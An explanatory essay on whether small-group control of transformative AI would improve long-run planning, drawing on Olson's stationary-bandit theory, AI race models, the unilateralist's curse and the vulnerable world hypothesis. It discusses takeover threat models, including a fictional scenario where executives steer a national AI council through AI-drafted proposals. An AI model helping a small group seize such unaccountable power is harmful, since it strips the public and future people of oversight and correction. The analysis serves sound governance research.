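# Would control of transformative technologies by a small group improve long-run planning?

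## What is being asked, and what long-run planning requires

Some technologies could give the people who control them power over everyone else. Most writers on the subject have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, though nuclear weapons raised a similar worry in the 1940s. If a small group came to control such a technology, would humanity become better or worse at planning for the long run, and would people living far in the future be better off? Planning well takes several abilities, and a small group could gain in some while losing in others.

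*Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional example of a small group gaining control of AI. A US company builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under one council of officials and executives, and the company takes three of the nine seats. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. By 2035 a handful of executives steer the council, because their AI systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

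Suppose these executives want to plan for the next thousand years. They have no election to win and no close competitor, so they can start projects whose benefits are centuries away. They can forbid dangerous research wherever they have power. But almost everything they read about the world has passed through their own systems, nobody can overrule them when they are wrong, and they may not care at all about the people alive in the year 3000.

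### Transformative technology, concentration of control, singleton

A *transformative technology* is one able to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The comparison comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser) shows how high that bar is by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

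Some technologies that fall short of the bar still matter here. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy without spreading through the economy as electricity did. On their account, such changes are practically irreversible, like the industrial and agricultural revolutions, meaning that no motivated group has the knowledge and resources to undo them. For a thousand-year plan, irreversibility probably matters more than economic breadth, so weapons and engineered pathogens belong in the discussion alongside AI.

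*Concentration of control* means that a few people decide how to use a transformative technology and no one else can overrule them. A *powerholder* is anyone with a real share in those decisions, or in decisions about the future that the technology makes possible. Many writers use looser terms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, counts rising inequality as part of "power centralization". A concentrated market alone does not meet the stricter definition. Three companies accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, according to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), but courts, legislatures and competitors can still constrain all three.

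The third term, *singleton*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation.

A singleton need not be a dictatorship, though people often read the word as a euphemism for one. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens elect the people who set its goals, or a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) if nothing could thwart its plans. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, if it coordinates behaviour across the whole world. A singleton can therefore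 include billions of powerholders.

A small group can also control a technology without ruling the world. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it could not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. 80,000 Hours argues that because no single institution makes all the important decisions today, people who used AI to seize one government might still be far from deciding everyone's future.

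The distinction matters because Bostrom's case for a singleton concerns coordination. Any singleton could end arms races, or stop a race to colonise space that uses up the resources being competed for. Those benefits come from having one agency at the top, whoever runs it, so his case does not by itself support control by a small group.

### The six parts of planning capacity

*Planning capacity* is the ability to choose long-run aims, act on them, learn from the results and keep going. For example, a coastal country would use this capacity to plan and build a sea wall that it will need in eighty years.

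- *Horizon* is how far into the future results still count in a decision-maker's choices. A minister who expects to leave office in four years has little to gain from the wall.
- *Freedom from obstruction and danger by rivals* has two sides. An opposition party can cancel the wall, and an enemy can bomb the city behind it.
- *Knowledge* covers what the planners know about the sea, the city and the likely effects of building.
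- *Correction* is the chance that somebody notices a mistake, such as a wall in the wrong place, and can get the planners to change course.
- *Durability* is how long the plan outlasts the people who made it.
- *Aims* settle whose welfare the plan serves. The wall may protect the whole city or only the district where the minister's friends live.

Improving one of these parts can worsen another. A plan that nobody can stop is protected from critics who are right as well as from foolish opponents. Rivals are dangerous, but they can also help correct mistakes. Bostrom notes that a state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and more successful neighbours may inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to prompt such corrections. So a change that improves one part of planning capacity, such as removing all rivals, can't count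 as an overall improvement until someone has checked its effect on the other five.

Aims need separate treatment from planning capacity, because a group can plan well for bad aims. If the aims are bad enough, every gain in competence makes the outcome worse. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans as permanent policy. Rome planned badly enough that its empire fell apart, and later generations were able to abolish slavery, though they did so very slowly. A Rome with a thousand-year horizon, no rivals and perfectly durable institutions might still have slaves.

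### The far future, and what could ruin it

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important things to consider when deciding what to do now. Calls for long-term thinking about climate or poverty usually concern decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists take seriously effects thousands or even millions of years away, as *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) explains. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) notes that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for a billion. Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives a cautious version of the argument. A billion years is ten million centuries, so ten billion lives per century would make 100 quadrillion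 lives, and even a 0.1% chance of that future adds 100 trillion lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today, which is a stronger claim than longtermism itself. Critics object that nobody can foresee such remote effects, and that the argument relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Assessing whether control by a small group would improve long-run planning requires only a modest version of longtermism, close to what *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) calls institutional longtermism, the view that we should give significant weight to institutions' very long-term effects when judging them.

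An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists extinction as one of four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates for good, develops its technology fully but in a way that is flawed beyond repair, or reaches a good position and then ruins it. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, which a cautious and well-meaning group might bring about by accident. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world, so that most future people have very low welfare. The term therefore covers both the disasters that concentration of control might prevent, such as extinction in a war,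 and the ones it might cause. Greaves adds that people living just after a global takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent, and so could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened.

Losses below this threshold can matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls a development a "grand challenge" if handling it well or badly shifts the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Its example is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources forever.

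### Compared with what?

Whether a small group would plan *better* depends on what would happen otherwise. There are four main alternatives:

- The technology spreads freely to many independent holders. Where the technology is dangerous, the usual word is *proliferation*.
- A few rivals, whether states or companies, each hold it and watch the others.
- Bodies that answer to the public control it, within one country or across many.
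- Nobody builds it, at least for some time.

The same group can look wise compared with one of these alternatives and reckless compared with another. For example, a committee of five might hold the only copy of a technique for making a pathogen that kills most of the people it infects. If the alternative is that any trained biologist can use the technique, the committee looks much safer. If the alternative is an international inspectorate that answers to elected governments, the committee has to offer something the inspectorate can't. And if nobody has discovered the technique yet, the best plan may be to leave it undiscovered, provided everyone else does the same.

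None of the alternatives is automatically the best. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), neither concentrated access to AI nor wide diffusion is safe by default, and the consequences depend on accountability, institutional constraints and whether anyone can contest decisions. Diffusion is physically dangerous, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says it could also help preserve checks on power. On the option of not building, the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* describes an ongoing dispute between people who want to pause AI progress and people who doubt that a pause would reduce the risk.

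Even a single world government could arise in either of two ways described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to govern the technology jointly. Only the first requires a small group that no one can overrule, so anyone defending concentration has to explain why the second would fail or come too late.

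### The two arguments in outline

The case for concentration needs seven premises. (1) Secure powerholders look further ahead than leaders who must win the next election or outrun a competitor. (2) When many independent holders have a dangerous technology, one of them eventually causes a catastrophe through malice, error or haste. (3) A small group could prevent this by keeping the technology out of other hands and ending the races in which developers skimp on safety. (4) It could gain control without causing a catastrophe. (5) It could keep a good plan going for centuries. (6) It would use these abilities to benefit future people. (7) No arrangement that shares power more widely would give most of the same protection. 80,000 Hours opposes such concentration but accepts that a sole AI developer would feel less pressure to cut corners, and that misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely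 if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. The sixth premise is easy to assume without defending it. Bostrom's reasons for favouring a singleton, for example, are reasons for favouring one "of a good type".

There are six arguments against control by a small group: (1) Trying to gain control invites war, sabotage and reckless development. (2) People willing to seize such power are likely to be bad custodians of it, and holding it makes them worse. (3) A small group knows less than a whole society and hears less criticism, so its mistakes go uncorrected. (4) Having fewer powerholders means fewer values in play and less moral reflection, which lowers the chance that anyone with a share of the future uses it well. (5) A transformative technology could let the group make its choices permanent, a form of *lock-in*, which is an event that greatly reduces the number of long-run outcomes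 that remain likely. (6) Other arrangements could reduce the dangers of proliferation and racing at less risk. Bostrom's version of the case is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a few people with unchecked power can do. It also admits that its specific arguments feel less robust than the intuition against handing the future to a handful of people, and that powerholders who cared about getting ethics right might reflect more than the world otherwise would. Durability counts as a benefit in the case for small-group control and a danger in the case against it, so showing that a small group's plans would last a thousand years does not by itself favour either side.

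## How far ahead the people in power look

The case for concentration assumes that secure rulers look further ahead than elected ones. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson cites a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy who thought that a king looks after his country as a homeowner looks after a house, fixing the wiring when it goes wrong. On this view, an elected leader is like a tenant with a short lease. Olson thought the villager was partly right and developed a theory to work out which part of his argument was correct.

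### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson got the idea while reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. A *roving bandit* takes whatever he can and leaves, so nobody has much reason to plant or build. A *stationary bandit* robs the same people every year. He collects more in the long run if he takes only part of what they produce, keeps other thieves away, and pays for public goods that make them more productive, such as order and roads. Olson called such a stake in a whole country's output an *encompassing interest*.

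McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, made the argument precise. Suppose a ruler takes a share *t* of national income *Y* in tax and spends *G* on public goods, so he keeps *tY* − *G*. One more unit of public goods costs him 1 and brings him *t* times the resulting rise in national income. He therefore stops when the last unit raises national income by 1/*t*. The country as a whole would gain from continuing until the last unit raised income by only 1.

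With *t* = 0.5, the ruler stops investing when another dollar would raise national income by less than $2. Suppose five projects each cost $1 billion and would raise national income by $4 billion, $3 billion, $2.1 billion, $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion. His half of these gains would be $2 billion, $1.5 billion, $1.05 billion, $0.9 billion and $0.6 billion. He builds the first three and rejects the last two, although both would earn the country more than they cost.

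A voting majority has a bigger stake, because its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling taxes. In one of Olson's examples, a majority earns three-fifths of national income in the market and transfers another fifth to itself. That gives it a four-fifths stake, so it stops increasing the transfers once the last dollar costs the country $1.25. An autocrat taking half of national income would go on until his last dollar cost the country $2. McGuire and Olson proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income transfers nothing to itself. But real democracies often yield to much narrower interests. Olson points out that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it can profit from a policy that costs society almost a hundred times the lobby's gain.

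If a ruling group left elected local governments in place, those governments would not pay for the projects the group rejects. Azfar and McGuire (2001) showed this with the same model in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. The group would already have raised taxes so high that a further tax would reduce output by as much as the new public goods would increase it. Citizens would have the same income before tax but pay more tax, so a local government that cared about them would not fund the projects.

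The prediction that autocrats underinvest may not hold when citizens can choose how much to work. Under that assumption, McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, found that an autocrat may provide more public capital than a benevolent government would. The autocrat's heavy taxes shrink the economy he lives off, and he may invest more to make up some of the loss. The model explains why a ruler would invest in his country at all, but it leaves out how far ahead he looks, which would have to be added to explain plans lasting decades or centuries.

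### How insecurity shortens the horizon

Olson argued informally that rulers who expect to stay in power longer have less reason to seize property. For example, a mill worth $100,000 might pay $8,000 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last five years would collect only $40,000 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the mill. A ruler who expects to last thirty years would collect $240,000, so he leaves it alone. In the extreme case, a "stationary bandit", who has settled down to collect taxes, sees no future for himself and goes back to taking whatever he can, as a "roving bandit" does.

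The same reasoning applies to benefits that arrive late. If a ruler has a chance *h* of losing power in any given year, and values a benefit only if he is still in power to enjoy it, he gives a benefit *T* years away a weight of (1 − *h*)^*T*. This leaves out ordinary impatience, which would lower all the weights.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Weight on a benefit 30 years away | 100 years away | 1,000 years away |
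|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.00003 | effectively 0 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Combining this with the 1/*t* rule shows how much insecurity discourages long-term investment. A ruler who takes half of national income will fund a project that pays off in thirty years only if it returns about 3.7 times its cost when *h* is 2%, and about 47 times its cost when *h* is 10%. Very few sea walls return that much. The last column weakens the case for concentration even more. A ruler with a 2% yearly risk of losing power expects to last fifty years, which is secure by historical standards, but still has practically no selfish reason to care about the year 3000.

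Rulers who care about their heirs should look further ahead. If a king wants his daughter to inherit, the relevant *h* is the yearly chance that the dynasty falls. Olson suggests that this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why so many societies accepted hereditary rule even though the king's son was almost never the most able candidate. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies, and reports that monarchies protect property relatively well. It attributes this to predictable succession and to insiders knowing who will belong to the next elite. Expropriation is more likely where insiders doubt that they will survive politically after the dictator has gone.

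That finding matters for a small group controlling AI. A council of nine might be safe from everyone outside it while each member worries about the other eight. The members would then plan for the short term, even though the council seems secure enough to plan far ahead.

Insecure rulers also have to buy support. The research tradition behind *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) explains why democracies tend to offer public goods while autocracies tend to reward the few people who keep the ruler in power. A sea wall, for example, protects everyone behind it, so a ruler who depends on a few generals would find it less expensive to reward them directly. The 2024 paper adds that an autocrat's policies can swing as those supporters become more or less uncertain, a source of volatility that its model does not produce in democracies.

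Even if an autocrat plans far ahead and promises never to seize anyone's property, by definition no judge can hold him to it. His subjects know that he might fall ill, face a plot or change his mind, so they invest less than they would under a government that courts could restrain. Olson concedes that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than typical autocrats. But in a secure democracy, people set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect the law to outlast whoever is in office.

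### Do voters punish foresight?

The best-known evidence that voters are short-sighted concerns natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined federal spending records with American counties' presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings. Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

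Yet preparedness was the far better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, and the next project would probably return less. Still, Olson's ruler should do better than an elected president in a case like this. If he took half of national income, and avoided damage counted as income, he would get back about $7.50 for every dollar he spent on preparedness, much of it within a few years.

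The researchers' explanation gives less support to the case for concentration. Voters responded about as much to relief over the three years before an election as to relief in the final year alone, so they weren't simply forgetting what happened early in the term. Even preparedness projects completed within a single presidential term earned no votes. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals instead. Giving presidents ten-year terms might therefore change little, since the problem is what voters give credit for.

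Politicians may also misread their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically assume that the public prefers help after a disaster, but voters care more about preparation than previously understood. This finding and Healy and Malhotra's could both be correct, because what people say they support can differ from how they vote. Healy and Malhotra also note how quickly interest can fade. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put flood protection first. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

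Elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades away. In the late 1990s Canada legislated a rise in public pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, largely to build up a fund for later retirees. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and identified three conditions for such investments. Leaders must feel reasonably safe from punishment by voters, they must expect the investment to benefit society, and political institutions must let them impose the cost on organised groups that would rather shift it to others.

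Jacobs's first condition supports the link between security and foresight. But a prime minister with a big majority and a divided opposition can meet it, even though voters can still remove her. Pension reform requires far less security than leaders would have if no one could overrule them.

### What autocrats have done with security

If Olson is right, autocrats should treat property better the longer they expect to rule. Clague, Keefer and colleagues, including Olson, tested this in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996). Nobody can observe a dictator's expectations, so they used the number of years he had been in power instead. Coup records from 1948 to 1982 suggest that this is reasonable. The chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. Many coups fail, so the chance of losing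 power was lower.

They then used six measures of how safe property and contracts were, covering up to 22 years ending in 1990. These included inflation, the share of money that people kept in banks rather than as cash, and risk ratings that firms sold to foreign investors. Within the same country, five of the six measures improved significantly the longer an autocrat stayed in power, compared with only one for elected leaders. The difference makes sense if a democracy's courts protect property whoever is in office, while the safety of property under an autocrat depends on what he expects to gain from his subjects.

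Ruling groups showed a similar pattern. When Clague and colleagues counted how long a party or royal family had held power, rather than how long one person had, all six measures were better under groups that had ruled longer, three of them significantly. A small group controlling AI would be more like these ruling groups than like an individual dictator.

The comparison with democracy depends on the democracy's age. For countries with the same income, the researchers predicted that new autocrats would score better than new democracies on four of the six measures after two years, but that democracies would score better on four after 25 years. Few autocrats last much longer than that, whereas many democracies do, and their courts keep accumulating precedents. So the premise holds up fairly well when a secure dictator is compared with a shaky new democracy, but badly when he is compared with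 a long-established one such as Switzerland.

Causation could also run the other way, since dictators who protect property may last longer because the economy does well. Clague and colleagues checked for this in several ways, and most of the checks supported their interpretation. The most direct check, which tried to isolate the effect of tenure by using the autocrat's age on taking power and the length of his predecessor's rule, was inconclusive. Of the six measures, one showed a significant effect in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

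A more basic objection is that not all rulers want to maximise their income. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), doubts that the stationary bandit is so much better than the roving one, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Both held power for decades and presided over famines that killed millions of the people whose work supported the state. Olson himself thought that the main harms of autocracy came from rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A longer horizon gives such a ruler more time to pursue these things.

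Climate change is a better test of foresight than respecting bank deposits for twenty years, because the costs of acting fall now and many of the benefits arrive after today's leaders are dead. Autocracies have no obvious advantage here. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) note that liberal democracies tend to have stricter climate policies and have made more progress in cutting emissions. They find no evidence yet that countries do worse on climate when their democratic institutions weaken.

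*Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* reports that democracies tend to emit less than non-democracies, but that periods of democratisation do not reduce emissions within a country in the same way. Wealth or some other lasting difference may explain why democracies emit less, or democratic institutions may take decades to affect emissions, as they seem to with property rights.

*Can autocracy handle climate change?* distinguishes making policy from carrying it out. An autocracy that cares about the climate may produce science-based policies efficiently, but it often struggles to find out whether local officials enforce them. On this account, a country's results depend more on its level of development than on its type of government. This makes it hard to argue that freedom from elections is what makes a government act on problems fifty years away, though it doesn't prove that democracies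 plan well for the climate.

### If AI makes rulers secure and workers unnecessary

All these autocrats depended on other people to stay in power. In Clague and colleagues' account, each officer obeys a dictator because he expects the other officers to obey, and the dictator loses power if that expectation fails. A small group whose AI systems reliably did its policing and fighting would not have this weakness, and *h* might fall far below any historical value. Much longer lifespans would remove the other limit on a ruler's personal horizon. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a benefit a thousand years away keeps more than a third of its weight, so even a selfish ruler would have reason to plan for it.

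But Olson's ruler looks after his subjects because they produce things he can tax. He forbids murder for the same reason a rancher protects cattle. Olson also explains that hunting and gathering bands had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. If AI systems and robots do nearly all useful work more cheaply than people can, everyone outside the ruling group is in a similar economic position to those captives.

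A school programme that costs $1 billion might raise national income by $4 billion today, which gives a ruler with *t* = 0.5 a return of $2 billion. In an economy that hardly uses human labour, the same programme might raise income by $0.1 billion and return him $0.05 billion. A longer horizon doesn't make the schools worthwhile to him, because it multiplies a return close to zero. He would still fund power stations and chip factories, and he would probably pay to deflect an asteroid, because it would threaten his data centres too. He has much less reason to pay for a vaccine for everyone when he could isolate himself and vaccinate his household.

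The tax rate changes as well. Olson's ruler stops short of taking everything because people who keep nothing stop working, but machines don't need that incentive. If the ruler can take the whole output without reducing it, *t* rises to 1, and under the 1/*t* rule he funds every project that returns more than its cost. He then maintains his property as perfectly as the village monarchist imagined, but other people are no longer a valuable part of it.

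A defender of concentration can reply that generosity would cost such a ruler little. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. If AI multiplied it by a hundred, giving eight billion people $50,000 each would take less than 4% of a year's output, and if AI multiplied it by a thousand, less than 0.4%. Slight goodwill, or a wish to be admired, might be enough to make the ruler share that much.

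This is a strong reply for people alive today, but it gives up what made Olson's theory attractive, which was that it explained why even a ruler with no goodwill would provide order and roads. The reply works only if the ruler has some goodwill and keeps it, since nobody could enforce the ruler's promise. A low price also doesn't guarantee that the ruler would pay. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

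The reply also covers only a small part of what longtermists care about. Supporting eight billion people would take a small share of such an economy's resources. Supporting the vast populations that could exist over millions of years might take most of them, and people who don't yet exist can't work for the ruler, threaten him or admire him. He could give everyone now alive a comfortable life, spend the other 99.6% on monuments to himself, and still permanently destroy most of the future's potential value.

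## Whether many holders of a dangerous technology can act safely

The best argument for concentrating control is that a planner who cares about the year 3000 still fails if another holder of a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe ten years from now.

### Racing to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

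Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. Lowering *s* also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time among *n* teams, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering *s* when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

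More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less reason to be careful. A sixth competitor doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners on safety, but it makes the team less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter. The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

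| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities, because they can tell when the race is close. The leader can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team, and when that lead is tiny, it skips nearly all of them.

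Having fewer teams isn't always safer in the model. When each team knows only its own capability, with *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Enmity can also matter more than the number of teams. In the top left cell of the table, halving *e* cuts the risk from 50% to zero without removing either team.

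### When rivals can see each other stop

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a small lead may improve a state's chances only slightly. This partly reverses the earlier finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. States that know each other's capabilities often discover that they are far apart and compete less, so the race is usually safer than when each knows only its own. Shared knowledge makes the race more dangerous only if small leads are decisive. The first nuclear race fits the newer result. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

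At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop. In the model, every advance carries some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

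If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to limit the danger. A firm that stops at the right point knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. In one numerical example, the rivals develop the technology for at most 15% longer than a monopolist would. In another, where profits depend more on being ahead, the limit is about 80%.

The results get much worse if firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. A firm that stops may then fall far behind before its rival notices, so both may race on until disaster is certain. In the version of the model that Fudenberg and Koh used to study trust, that outcome becomes unavoidable when firms also have little trust that their rival is rational. The danger in this model comes less from having two developers than from their inability to see and believe each other's restraint. Other models also find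 room for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard can sometimes agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A monopoly doesn't guarantee safety either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, because the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down relative to its competitors. But Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profits exceeds the added chance of disaster, so it would accept a 2% chance of losing everything for a 3% rise in profits. If the disaster is human extinction, that is a terrible bargain for everyone else, including all future people, and the firm doesn't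 count their losses.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that racing itself causes recklessness. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices after the researchers accounted for race position and earlier moves. An idealised game differs greatly from a national AI programme, but the result suggests that putting cautious people in charge of each project might help less than hoped.

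### The most optimistic holder decides

Having many holders can cause trouble even if nobody is racing. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, and all of them want only what is best for humanity. Nineteen decide that doing so would cause more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and releases the aerosols, which changes the climate for everyone.

When several holders can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a harmful project by mistake rises with their number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each holder estimates a project's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation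 of 1. A single holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one holder makes this mistake is about 50% with four holders and 97% with twenty.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and changed his mind. He told colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he decided he had overestimated the German threat.

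Giving the decision to one holder would remove the curse. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. The group then no longer acts too often on average, but nothing protects it from the tallest person's mistakes. In the example above, the chance of a wrongful act would be 16%. If five holders took a binding majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would be about 3%. So the curse is a good argument for deciding together, but a much weaker one for letting one person or a small group decide alone. However, it would be difficult to make the vote binding on a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

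The same arithmetic applies when any member can block a project, except that the most pessimistic member decides. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for instance, has a veto. A long-run plan that needs everyone's consent may therefore never start. This risk is lower with fewer members, which is another advantage of a small group.

The main objection is that unilateral action has sometimes done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past may have been too deferential, so the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independent action. They also show that sufficiently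 rational holders can protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence before acting as the number of holders grows. Neither point is very reassuring about engineered pathogens, because even many useful leaks wouldn't make up for one release that killed most of humanity.

### Technologies that anyone could use to kill millions

Some holders will want to do harm. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because science students everywhere would eventually have worked out the method. A few people would use such a bomb out of hatred or delusion, or to extort money. Nobody could deter all of them, since some would accept their own deaths.

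The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation, Bostrom means destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He lists three features of the present world that would have to change enough to prevent this: states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

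Concentration would help with some of the vulnerabilities he describes and not with others.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Would control by a small group help? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few individuals cause mass destruction | Yes, if the group can keep the technology from everyone else |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Yes, if the group leaves no armed rivals |
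| Worse global warming | Millions of people each do a little damage for private gain | Only if the group can also restrain the public |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment has a hidden danger and destroys the planet | No, unless the group is more careful |

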